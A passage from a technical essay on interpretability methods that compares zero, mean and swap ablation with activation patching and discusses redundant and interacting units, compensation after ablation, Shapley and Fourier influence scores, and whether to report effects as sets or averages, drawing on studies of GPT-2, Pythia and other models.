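| Same relation | 0.081 | little change from 0.067 |

The MLP block appears to carry mainly information about the relation, and the attention layer mainly about the subject. These comparisons are more convincing than δ alone because both sides use natural values and differ only in what the prompts share. But random noise in the MLP block gave a score of 0.101, compared with 0.181 for ordinary donors, so disturbance alone could explain much of the swap effect.

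#### The change in ranking

*Beyond Importance* reports that the first MLP block ranks first of 24 components by swapping but ninth by zero ablation. Two other methods, one based on slopes, rank it 11th and 13th. The difference between first and ninth may come largely from squaring the effects rather than from the replacement value. The swap score squares each change in M first, whereas the zero-ablation ranking probably uses the average fall in M, as it does in the paper's pruning test, so increases and decreases can cancel. In an appendix table that compares squared effects, the block ranks first under swap, zero and mean replacement.

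The theory behind δ does not fully fit the results either. *Beyond Importance* assumes that the output is roughly linear in the component's value. The swap score can then be at most twice the zero score, as in the straight-line formulas. But the reported ratio of swap score to zero score is 2.31 for the first MLP block in GPT-2 small and 5.37 for the same block in Qwen, so at least one of the assumptions must fail noticeably for these components.

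As a check, the paper repeated the comparison with mean ablation and again found a positive difference, 0.067. This adds little evidence because, under the straight-line formulas, a random swap always has twice the squared effect of mean ablation. The difference would therefore be positive for any component that varies and affects the output, whether it provides content or support.

Neither swap scores nor zero ablation was consistently better for choosing which components to keep. With the top two components by swap score kept and the other 22 set to zero, GPT-2 small chose the correct answer 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for the top two by zero ablation. With four components kept, the zero-ablation ranking did slightly better, at 78.0 per cent against 75.4. With eight, the two rankings were almost equal.

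### Evidence for choosing a value

The best replacement value depends on what the researcher wants to predict. If a developer plans to delete a component whose output the network adds to a running total, zero ablation reproduces the deletion exactly, because the deleted component will contribute zero to the total. This holds even if zero is not a natural value for the component. If the developer instead plans to build the component's average output into the next layer as a constant, mean ablation is the exact test. The developer can check either prediction by running the smaller network before any retraining.

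Testing a claim that a unit carries particular information requires replacing the unit's value with its natural value on another input, the donor. If the claim is true, donors with the same information should leave the output unchanged, and donors that differ only in that information should move the output towards the network's answer for the donor. Swaps are good evidence for the claim if they follow this pattern and do so better than noise of a similar size. If donors with the same information disrupt the output as much as other donors do, the unit probably matters for a different reason.

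A researcher should search a range of replacement values to support a claim about what a unit could do if a fault, an attack or an unfamiliar input changed it. Setting that range mainly requires evidence of which values the unit reaches on varied data, or which values an attacker could cause. The slope of the output with respect to the unit's value is enough only for small changes, and the researcher can test how far its predictions hold by making increasingly large changes.

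When the purpose does not determine the replacement value, a researcher can try values across the unit's whole natural range and record the effect of each. If the effect is nearly constant, the choice hardly matters. In the OR gate, the effect would jump from 1/8 to 3/8 at a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1, so the result of replacing the unit's value with its mean would depend on which side of the threshold the mean falls.

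## Redundant and interacting units

Testing one unit at a time can be misleading, even with an agreed replacement value, because the result depends on the other units. If two units carry the same signal, removing either one alone may have no effect, although removing both would break the network.

### Two copies of one signal

Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, both copy the input a, and the output is y = h₁ OR h₂. Let a = 1 be the clean input and a = 0 the corrupted one. Zero ablation of h₁ never changes the output, because h₂ keeps the output at 1 when a is 1, and h₁ is already 0 when a is 0. But denoising h₁ restores the clean output, because setting h₁ to its clean value of 1 in the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1.

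If the output is instead y = h₁ AND h₂, the pattern reverses. Zero ablation of h₁ changes the output whenever a is 1, while denoising h₁ has no effect because h₂ is still 0.

| | y = h₁ OR h₂ | y = h₁ AND h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean difference of h₁ | NOT a | a |
| Zero ablation of h₁ | never changes the output | changes it when a = 1 |
| Noising h₁ in the clean run | no effect | output falls from 1 to 0 |
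| Denoising h₁ in the corrupted run | output rises from 0 to 1 | no effect |

We could have predicted both patching results from the Boolean difference. Since h₁ always differs between the two runs, noising it changes the output if h₁ is observable at a = 1, and denoising it changes the output if h₁ is observable at a = 0.

Each unit is sufficient but not necessary for an output of 1 in the OR network, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND network. These findings depend on the state of the other unit, which is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. Noising and denoising gave the same result in the running example, y = h OR c, because c had the same value in both runs.

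### Changing several units together

Observability has a blind spot of its own here. At a = 1 in the OR network, flipping either unit alone changes nothing, so this input is a don't-care for both of them. Flipping both changes the output from 1 to 0. To detect this, we can extend the downstream function to two units, g(x, v₁, v₂), and define a *joint difference*:

D₁₂(x) = g(x, h₁(x), h₂(x)) XOR g(x, NOT h₁(x), NOT h₂(x)).

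In the OR network, D₁₂ is 1 on both inputs. The joint difference can also miss influence that single flips reveal. If y = h₁ XOR h₂, flipping either unit alone always changes the output, but flipping both never does. To show that a group of k two-valued units has no influence on the output for a given input, we must try all 2ᵏ − 1 alternative settings of the group.

We can also measure how far the effect of a joint ablation departs from the sum of the separate effects. Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₁₂ be the falls in the output when we set h₁, h₂ or both to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* defines the interaction between two units as

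I₁₂ = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂.

At a = 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR network and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND network. For a network that outputs the sum h₁ + h₂, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A positive interaction indicates that the units can replace each other, and a negative one that they depend on each other. For three or more units, the same method also subtracts the interactions of all smaller groups.

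Circuit designers run into the same problem when they simplify several gates at once. In the OR network, a designer could replace either h₁ or h₂ with a constant 0 without changing the output, but replacing both would fix the output at 0. *Compatible don't-cares* avoid this by limiting each gate to a smaller set of don't-cares, chosen so that a designer can use all the sets together without changing any output. In the example, a designer can keep the don't-care at a = 1 for h₁ or for h₂, but not for both.

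This safety limits how much a circuit can be simplified. The older program that Mishchenko and Brayton compared with theirs used compatible don't-cares, and it removed 39 literals from the benchmark circuit k2, while theirs removed 265. Units that have no effect when a researcher ablates them one at a time are like incompatible don't-cares. Removing any one of them is safe for the inputs tested, but removing all of them may not be.

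### The dissociation theorem

Patching and ablation can also disagree when units do not interact at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a network that decides between two answers by the sign of a score,

s(x) = s₀(x) + β₁α₁(x) + … + βₙαₙ(x),

where αᵢ(x) is the activity of unit i on input x, βᵢ is its fixed effect on the score, and s₀(x) covers the rest of the network. Let A be the donor input and B the receiver, with a positive score on A and a negative one on B. Then

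- patching unit i from A into B changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)),
- ablating unit i on B changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(B).

Patching therefore measures the effect of the difference between the unit's values on the two inputs, while ablation measures the effect of its value on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small.

Khemais constructs a case in which patching any single unit flips the decision but ablating any single unit does not. The case has three units, with s₀ = 0.5 and every βᵢ = 1. Each unit is 1 on A and −0.5 on B, so the score on B is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Patching one unit raises the score by 1.5, to 0.5, which flips the decision. Ablating one unit raises it by only 0.5, to −0.5, so the decision is unchanged. Ablating all three raises it to 0.5, which flips the decision.

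The same construction works with a single unit, although Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy. If s₀ is −0.5, the score on B is again −1, patching the unit raises it to 0.5, and ablating the unit raises it to −0.5. The two results disagree because patching replaces the unit's value with 1 and ablation replaces it with 0. In this model, noising and denoising always move the score by equal and opposite amounts, so the theorem does not explain why they differ in the OR and AND networks.

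The proof assumes that the units' contributions add up, that removing one leaves everything else unchanged, and that the score depends linearly on their sum. In a transformer, removing a unit usually changes what later layers compute, so the second assumption often fails. Khemais derives the exact error for an attention head and the MLP block in the same layer. The error is zero if only the MLP block is removed, because the head runs first, but it is usually nonzero if the head is removed.

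#### Tests on trained networks

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that look up a value by its key. A marker indicates whether the prompt shows the key itself (format A) or a substitute that the network must first translate back (format B). In one network, patching the output of the first MLP block flipped the answer in 85 per cent of cases, with a median recovery of 1.043. When Khemais instead removed the directions that distinguish the two formats from the block's weights, the network still answered 57 per cent of the receiver inputs correctly. The two results clearly differ, although the ablation did have an effect, causing errors on 43 per cent of inputs. A search had found no other single site in this network that was sufficient under patching, so redundancy between sites is an unlikely explanation here too.

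Another network gives a clearer example of how the effect of removing a unit can depend on what else is missing. Ablating one attention head made the network translate keys that needed no translation. It made this error on 93 per cent of format A inputs, while 96.3 per cent of format B answers were correct. Ablating the same head together with the MLP block in its layer instead made the network fail to translate on 97.7 per cent of format B inputs, while 99.7 per cent of format A answers were correct.

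Across 39 combinations of ablated units in five networks, the additive model's predictions matched the real network less often as the measured interactions grew (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 combinations failed when Khemais applied it to all 39. A large interaction is therefore a useful warning that the additive model's predictions may be wrong, but there is no established threshold below which one can ignore interactions.

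### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

Noising misses redundant units and denoising misses units that need each other, so the two tests together can distinguish these cases. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use both tests to classify the connections between components of GPT-2 small. They look for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Connections that appear only in the noising circuit count as AND connections, those only in the denoising circuit as OR connections, and those in both as ADDER connections, which contribute independently.

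They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much of that component's effect on the output remained. The last column gives the interaction calculated from their figures.

| Gate | Both kept | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 | 0.03 |

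The AND and OR connections behave almost like ideal logic gates, and the ADDER connections almost like a plain sum. The single-removal results were expected, because Chen and colleagues had used similar tests to sort the connections. The joint removals are better evidence, particularly for the OR gates, where removing both connections eliminates the whole effect even though each seems dispensable on its own.

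The classification also agrees with earlier manual analyses of the recipient task. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. For example, induction heads need input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that record the preceding token.

Adding denoising also helped find parts of the circuit that noising had missed. In a comparison of two circuits, each with 5,000 connections found by a fast approximation to patching, removing the one found by noising alone left the model with 29 per cent accuracy on the recipient task, while removing the one found by both tests left it with 9 per cent.

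The proportions of the three gates depend heavily on the search method. A greedy search, which tests connections in turn and discards those with small effects, found nearly equal numbers of each. The fast approximation found considerably fewer OR connections. A method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections and few of the other two types. The proportions also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. Chen and colleagues recommend making the circuits about equal in size, but if they are exactly equal, removing the shared connections leaves equal numbers of AND and OR connections in any model. These proportions are therefore weak evidence about how common redundancy is in GPT-2.

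Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover XOR gates. If both inputs to an XOR gate change between the clean and corrupted runs, changing either one alone has an effect in both runs. The method would class the two inputs as ADDER connections, even though changing both together has no effect.

### Compensation after ablation

In the OR network, ablating h₁ does not change the value of h₂. In a transformer, ablating one unit can change the values of later units. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often had a much larger effect on the output and partly made up for the loss. Most other attention layers hardly changed. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout.

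Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a network compensates when one attention head is ablated. They compared the amount a head adds directly to the correct answer's logit with the fall in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 2 logits but ablating it lowers the total by only 0.5, the rest of the network has compensated for 1.5. In Pythia-1B, tested on a million tokens of text, the network partly compensated for many heads in later layers. This happened even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layers after them. One source of the compensation is the final normalization step, which rescales what remains after ablation.

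#### Finding backups

Ordinary tests may miss a unit that becomes important only after another is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup unit can have the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant one. It proposes ablating a chosen primary group first, then measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining unit has grown.

Earlier researchers had identified three primary name mover heads and eight backups in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three primary heads changed the correct name's lead by only 0.28 logits from its normal value of 2.57. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

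The conditional method ranked the backups above other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact network scored 0.665. When the researchers first ablated other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the conditional method's score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads rather than on disturbing the network. The comparison somewhat favours the conditional method, because earlier researchers had also ablated the name movers to decide which heads to label as backups. In a further test that doesn't rely on those labels, the researchers removed the primary heads and then held the heads selected by the method at their normal outputs. The correct name's lead fell sharply.

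The method needs two runs for each candidate, plus two reference runs. Measuring every pairwise interaction between the candidates and the primary group would take many more runs and would still miss interactions among three or more units. But the researcher has to know the primary group in advance.

#### Backups or counterweights

Units that compensate for an ablation may have been active beforehand rather than dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating units are usually "counterweights", which oppose the ablated unit in normal operation and stop opposing it once it is removed.

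The drop in output after one ablation cannot show whether a second unit is a counterweight or a dormant backup. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, with h₁ = 2. When we set h₁ to 0, a counterweight with h₂ = 3 − h₁/2 rises from 2 to 3, and a dormant backup with h₂ = max(0, 1 − h₁) rises from 0 to 1. In both cases the output falls by 1, whereas it would fall by 2 if h₂ stayed fixed. Setting h₁ to 1.5 distinguishes the two, because the counterweight rises to 2.25 while the backup stays at 0.

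Ahmad and colleagues therefore used a range of replacement values. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect. They moved these core neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on this scale for different prompts. If a later unit is a counterweight, its contribution should follow a straight line,

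E(λ) = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. A unit that switches on only after a large change should stay flat and then bend.

Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the core neurons. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

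This is good evidence that many compensating units are active before any ablation, but weaker evidence that this earlier activity explains compensation in general. The researchers had selected the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, and a few points that fit a straight line cannot rule out a slight curve. The response also levelled off beyond λ = −1, so the linear relationship may not hold for stronger interventions.

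### Measuring joint influence

A layer with n units has 2ⁿ subsets, so testing them all soon becomes impractical as n grows. Researchers have to search for the important subsets or summarize the effects of all of them in one score for each unit.

#### Fourier coefficients

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) presents a search for groups of neurons whose joint state predicts an output. The method reduces each neuron in a layer to on (+1) or off (−1) and writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of neurons. Each term is the product of the subset's neuron values, multiplied by a *Fourier coefficient*, which is the average, over all on/off patterns, of the output times that product.

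For two units, with the output also written as +1 or −1, the coefficients are:

| Output | Constant | h₁ | h₂ | h₁h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ OR h₂ | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| h₁ AND h₂ | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| h₁ XOR h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The sign of the last coefficient distinguishes OR from AND. A unit's Boolean influence is the share of patterns on which flipping the unit changes the output, and it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain the unit. This sum is ½ for both OR and AND and 1 for XOR, so it doesn't distinguish OR from AND.

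Reing and colleagues adapt the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to avoid calculating all 2ⁿ coefficients. The algorithm uses random samples to estimate the sum of the squared coefficients for a family of subsets, and discards the family if the sum is below a threshold. The running time grows with the number of neurons times the number of subsets above the threshold. This is fast if a few coefficients dominate, but the search misses influence that is spread thinly over many subsets.

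The method analyses patterns that occur on real inputs and sets the output to zero for all others. This avoids unnatural states, but if h₁ and h₂ are copies, they are always both on or both off, and the patterns that would distinguish OR from AND never occur. The OR and AND networks then have the same coefficients, ½ for each unit and 0 for the pair. The algorithm includes a filter that detects such duplicates, but only an intervention can show whether the output needs one copy or both.

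Reducing neurons to on or off also discards how active they are. Reing and colleagues found that every on-off pattern in their experiments corresponded to a single set of exact values, but they are unsure whether this holds for other networks.

#### Shapley values

*Shapley values*, from game theory, divide a joint result among the players who produced it. To apply them to ablation, we start with every unit ablated, restore the units one at a time, and record how much each changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders of restoration.

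In the OR network at a = 1, whichever unit we restore first raises the output to 1, and the other adds nothing. In the AND network, only the unit we restore last changes the output. Averaged over both orders, each unit has a Shapley value of ½ in both networks. Shapley values thus reflect the contribution of backup units, which single ablations miss, but they don't distinguish units that replace each other from units that depend on each other. Calculating them exactly also requires testing every combination of ablated units, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations per input for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

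Pham, Galfrè and Milazzo (2026), in *Efficient Shapley values computation for Boolean network models of gene regulation*, define a score that takes less computation. They fix one gene at a time to 0 (a knock-out) or 1 (a knock-in) and take a weighted sum of the effects over all settings of the network's inputs. Because they never knock out two genes together, the knock-out score can miss redundant units, as single ablation does. In the OR network, it is 0 for both units, and only the knock-in score shows their influence. The weights are largest for the settings in which all inputs are off or all are on. With three inputs, each of these two settings counts three times as much as any other.

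Pham and colleagues work backwards from the target gene instead of simulating each knock-out. They pass an input setting back through a gate only if the gate's other input would let a change through, and they separately simulate paths that split and rejoin. This reduces the computation from the order of n²2ⁿ to n2ⁿ, which is still exponential. The result is exact for networks without feedback loops and approximate for others.

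#### Fitting single and pair effects

It takes less computation to ablate or alter many different groups of units and fit a model to the results. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) starts with one effect for each unit and adds effects for pairs only if they improve predictions for groups left out of the fitting. With 144 heads, there are 10,296 pairs, far fewer than the number of subsets. However, the fitted model will miss interactions that need three or more units.

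On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, including pair effects improved the predictions. Of three pairings between groups of heads, the pairing of the name movers with the heads that counteract them helped most. On a task about refusing requests in Qwen-2.5-7B, single effects alone explained 98.3 per cent of the variation in the held-out results, after a correction for the size of the intervention, and adding pair effects gave no detectable improvement.

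## A set of inputs or a single score

Researchers who study the same unit with the same replacement value can report the result as a list of the inputs on which the output changed, or as a single number, such as the share of inputs on which it changed or the average size of the change. A circuit designer who wants to simplify a gate needs the list, because the simpler circuit has to give the right output on every input. Interpretability researchers often have to rank thousands of units, so they usually report a number.

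### How a score summarizes a set

Let P(x) be the probability of input x and S the change set. The share of inputs on which the output changes is

P(S) = Σ P(x), summed over the inputs x in S.

This number is also the mean of an influence map e(x) that equals 1 on the inputs in S and 0 on all others. When effects vary in size, e(x) is the size of the effect on input x, and the global score is still the mean, E[e(x)].

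A mean of this kind also summarizes a family of sets, one for each threshold t, containing the inputs on which the effect is at least t. Behavioural coverage is the share of all inputs that are in the set. If we plot it against t, the area under the curve equals the average size of the effect. Suppose one unit has an effect of 2 on half of all inputs, another has an effect of 10 on a tenth of them, and both have no effect otherwise. Both units have a mean effect of 1. When the threshold rises from 1 to 5, the first unit's coverage falls from 50 per cent to 0, while the second's stays at 10 per cent.

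The Boolean influence of a variable is the share of inputs on which flipping that variable flips the function's value. It is a score of the first kind, with all inputs equally likely. To apply it to an internal unit, we treat the forced value v as one more variable of g(x, v). The unit's influence is then the share of inputs in its observability set, which is 4/8 in the running example.

Zhang and colleagues use influence to decide whether two functions are the same apart from the order of their inputs and any inversions. A variable in one function can correspond only to a variable with the same influence in the other, which quickly rules out many pairings. But variables with equal influence may still play different roles, so their program also compares the functions' truth tables. It ran up to 5.5 times as fast as the best existing program.

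### The selector

A selector shows how much a score can leave out. Let the inputs be s, a and b, let h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and let

y = (s AND h₁) OR (NOT s AND h₂).

The output copies h₁ when s is 1 and h₂ when s is 0. The Boolean difference is therefore s for h₁ and NOT s for h₂. We can add a third unit, h₃, which copies s and passes it to both gates. Flipping h₃ makes the output copy the other unit, which changes the result only if a and b differ.

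| Unit | Observability set | Score, all inputs equally likely | Score, s = 1 on 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | s = 1 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| h₂ | s = 0 | 1/2 | 0.99 |
| h₃ | a ≠ b | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three units score 1/2 on uniform inputs. The scores don't show that h₁ and h₂ never matter on the same input, or that the third unit selects which one matters. When s = 1 becomes rare, h₁'s score falls almost to 0 and h₂'s rises by the same amount, even though the circuit and the set of inputs on which each unit matters have not changed.

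If we know the sets, we can calculate the new scores from the new input probabilities. The old scores give only a bound. If no input becomes more than w times as likely as before, a unit's score can grow by at most a factor of w. Here the inputs with s = 0 become 1.98 times as likely, so the bound allows a score of 1/2 to rise as high as 0.99 or to fall.

The other definitions have the same problem. Zero-ablating h₁ changes the output when s and a are both 1, so its score falls from 1/4 to 0.005.

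### Effects that cancel

Effects with opposite signs cancel in a signed average. If y = h XOR c and c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, changing h from 0 to 1 changes y by 0 on average, but the unit's Boolean influence is 1 because flipping h always changes y.

In a transformer, such cancellation can occur within a single input. The same attention head runs at every position in the text, and a connection from it may help the correct answer at one position and harm it at another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this changes the ranking of connections in GPT-2 small on the recipient task. They ranked the connections by attribution patching twice, first adding up the absolute scores at all positions, then adding up the signed scores within each example before taking the absolute value. The top 1 per cent of the two rankings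 differed in 17.1 per cent of the connections, compared with 3.9 per cent when they repeated one ranking method on different subsets of the data.

Summing can also rank a connection with a small effect at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues compared the sum over positions with the largest value at any position, 17.5 per cent of the connections in the top 1 per cent differed, against 3.6 per cent for the control. They call this overestimation, but many small effects may add up to more than one large effect. The comparison shows that the ranking depends on how effects are combined across positions, but not which ranking is better.

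### The case for scores and the trouble with sets

Averages are popular because they give each unit a single score, which fits in a table and can be used to rank thousands of units. A score can also reflect the size of an effect, whereas a change set treats shifts of 0.6 and 6 logits alike if both cross the threshold. A thousand random inputs are enough to estimate the share of inputs on which the output changes to within about 3 percentage points, however many inputs are possible, but the sample may include none of the rare inputs on which a unit matters.

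A set can be too large to write down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. When the output is a real number, a set also needs a threshold for what counts as a change, and the choice of threshold may determine the result. Suppose replacing a unit's value shifts the output by 0.1 on 60 per cent of inputs and by 1 on the rest. The change set contains every input if the threshold is 0.05 and 40 per cent of them if it is 0.5.

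The most serious difficulty with a set of inputs is probably generalization. We can't use a list of tested prompts on which the output changed to predict what will happen on a new prompt unless we can say what the listed prompts have in common. A score from a random sample at least applies to new inputs from the same source.

### Maps, classes and rules

Several kinds of report fall between a full list and a single number. A researcher can keep the influence map, recording the size of the effect on each tested input or fitting a model that predicts it. Alternatively, they can divide the inputs into classes and give a score for each. The global score is then the weighted average

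E[e(x)] = Σ P(class) × (mean effect in that class).

A third option is a short rule that describes the change set. For h₁ in the selector, the rule is "s = 1". It would be just as short if the circuit had a hundred more inputs that didn't affect whether h₁ is observable.

These reports differ in what they predict for h₁ when s = 1 falls from half of all inputs to 1 per cent.

| Report, based on uniform inputs | Content for h₁ | Predicted score after the shift |
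|---|---|---|
| Global score | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Scores for a = 0 and a = 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Scores for s = 0 and s = 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.01 |
| Rule | observable when s = 1 | 0.01 |

The correct value is 0.01. Scores for classes help only if the classes follow a distinction that the network makes. Otherwise, dividing the inputs doubles the length of the report and adds nothing.

Haklay and colleagues faced the same problem when they divided texts into parts. Their method gives each connection a separate score at each position, but position 7 may hold a verb in one sentence and a name in another. So they define a *schema*, which divides every example of a task into the same sequence of labelled spans. For example, in "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", one span holds the subject and others hold parts of the first date. They add up the scores within each span, then average these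 sums over examples.

They used 500 examples of each task to find circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and another 500 to test them. Circuits that distinguished positions agreed with the full model's predictions at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't. On the date task, these circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Some advantage was inevitable, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include each chosen connection at every position.

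The choice of spans also affected how faithful the circuits were. When a language model wrote the schema from the text alone, it put all four digits of the first date in one span, and the resulting small circuits were less faithful. When it was also given the tokens GPT-2 was most sensitive to, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema did, and the circuits were about as faithful as those from that schema.

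This is good evidence that a connection's influence depends on where in the text it operates. It does not show that different examples of a task rely on different connections, since one circuit serves all of them. Haklay and colleagues also average the scores with their signs, so positive and negative effects can still cancel within a span or between examples.

### Explaining one input

The opposite extreme from a global score is an explanation of a single decision. Chan, Tarraf and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Constraints to Causality* for a network whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1. They translate the network into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events occur, so that each step of the calculation becomes a visible event. They then run the net on two inputs that differ in one feature and compare the sequences of events.

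Their example has two inputs and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 computes the sign of x₂ − x₁, neuron 2 computes the sign of x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sign of minus their sum. The paper's calculations count the sign of 0 as +1, although its formal definition makes it −1. If the sign of 0 is +1, the output is −1 only when both neurons are +1, so each neuron is observable exactly when the other is +1.

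| x₁, x₂ | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output | Observable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | both |
| −1, +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | neuron 2 |
| +1, −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | neuron 1 |
| +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | both |

Changing the input from (−1, −1) to (−1, +1) changes the output from −1 to +1. Neuron 1 stays at +1 and neuron 2 flips, so Chan and colleagues attribute the change to neuron 2. This attribution is correct for this pair of inputs, but if we change x₁ instead of x₂, neuron 1 flips and neuron 2 stays the same. Both neurons are observable on (−1, −1), and each is observable on three of the four inputs.

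Comparing two runs identifies the neuron that carried one particular change, as activation patching would, but does not describe the neuron's influence in general. Chan and colleagues want to help engineers tell whether a wrong classification is an isolated case or a systematic flaw, and they present the trace as a first step. The next step would require many traces, or a rule that covers them. They extracted this trace by hand and describe the work as early.

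### Do different examples rely on different units?

If the units that matter change from one example to the next, a score for a whole task will describe no single example well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines this in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the recipient task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers ranked the model's units by their estimated effect and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits.

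They measured *reuse*, the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They also measured a *specificity gap*, how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's. They repeated the ablations with means instead of zeros. They estimated effects with EAP-IG and RelP, two faster methods related to activation patching. EAP-IG averages slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, and RelP calculates slopes with modified rules.

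| Units and method | Median reuse | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The large components recur across examples but hardly distinguish one task from another, while neurons recur less and distinguish tasks better. This may be because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and can rank high on every example even if different neurons inside it are influential each time. Its score is already an average over parts that may behave differently.

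The gaps for neurons are good evidence that influence depends on the task, because they hold for both replacement values and both methods of estimation. The evidence about examples within a task is weaker. The repeat with mean ablation used the circuits already found, so it did not test the reuse figures. Each example's neuron circuit also contains at least 22,000 neurons, many of which may have effects too small to rank reliably. The two methods of estimation often disagreed as well. For heads and MLP blocks, their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

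The researchers also repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and found 256 features shared by at least half of the examples of the recipient task. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they ablated all 256, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

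That is plausible, since a feature for one name should matter only when the name appears. But each example's own list contained more than 1,000 features, so some of the damage may come from removing more features. Ablating one example's list on another example would control for this.

### Different circuits with the same function

A difference between two lists of units does not prove a difference in influence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides the clearest evidence of this. It tested five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The prompt contains five words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeats the first five words, and the model has to predict the target. The task was the same in all five conditions, but four drew their words from different bands of frequency in the training data, and the fifth, a control, mixed the bands. The researchers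 ran a greedy search for a circuit three times in each condition for each model, which produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band. Someone who compared only the lists might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different routes.

The researchers therefore tested whether the connections found in only one condition were useful only there. They started from the core that all five conditions shared, added one condition's own connections, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the connections' own condition. Only 1 to 2 per cent of these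 connections appeared in all three searches for their condition, so most of the differences between lists came from the search. If two connections can replace each other, a greedy search has to drop one, and small differences in the data can decide which.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the same condition. The researchers attribute it to resample ablation, because it almost disappeared with zero ablation. This argument is weak for the three largest models, since zero ablation left them with almost no accuracy to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in these models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, though not statistically significant. A modest dependence on word frequency therefore remains possible.

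Circuits with equal accuracy could also differ in which inputs they get right. The researchers checked how often two circuits agreed on whether an example was right or wrong, and in models above 70 million parameters they agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. Pairs from different bands agreed slightly more often than pairs from the same band, which is further evidence against specialization by frequency. But the agreement is not high for circuits this accurate, since two circuits that each answer 88 per cent of examples correctly would agree on 79 per cent if their errors were unrelated. The circuits may therefore fail on different examples.

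#### A trained selector

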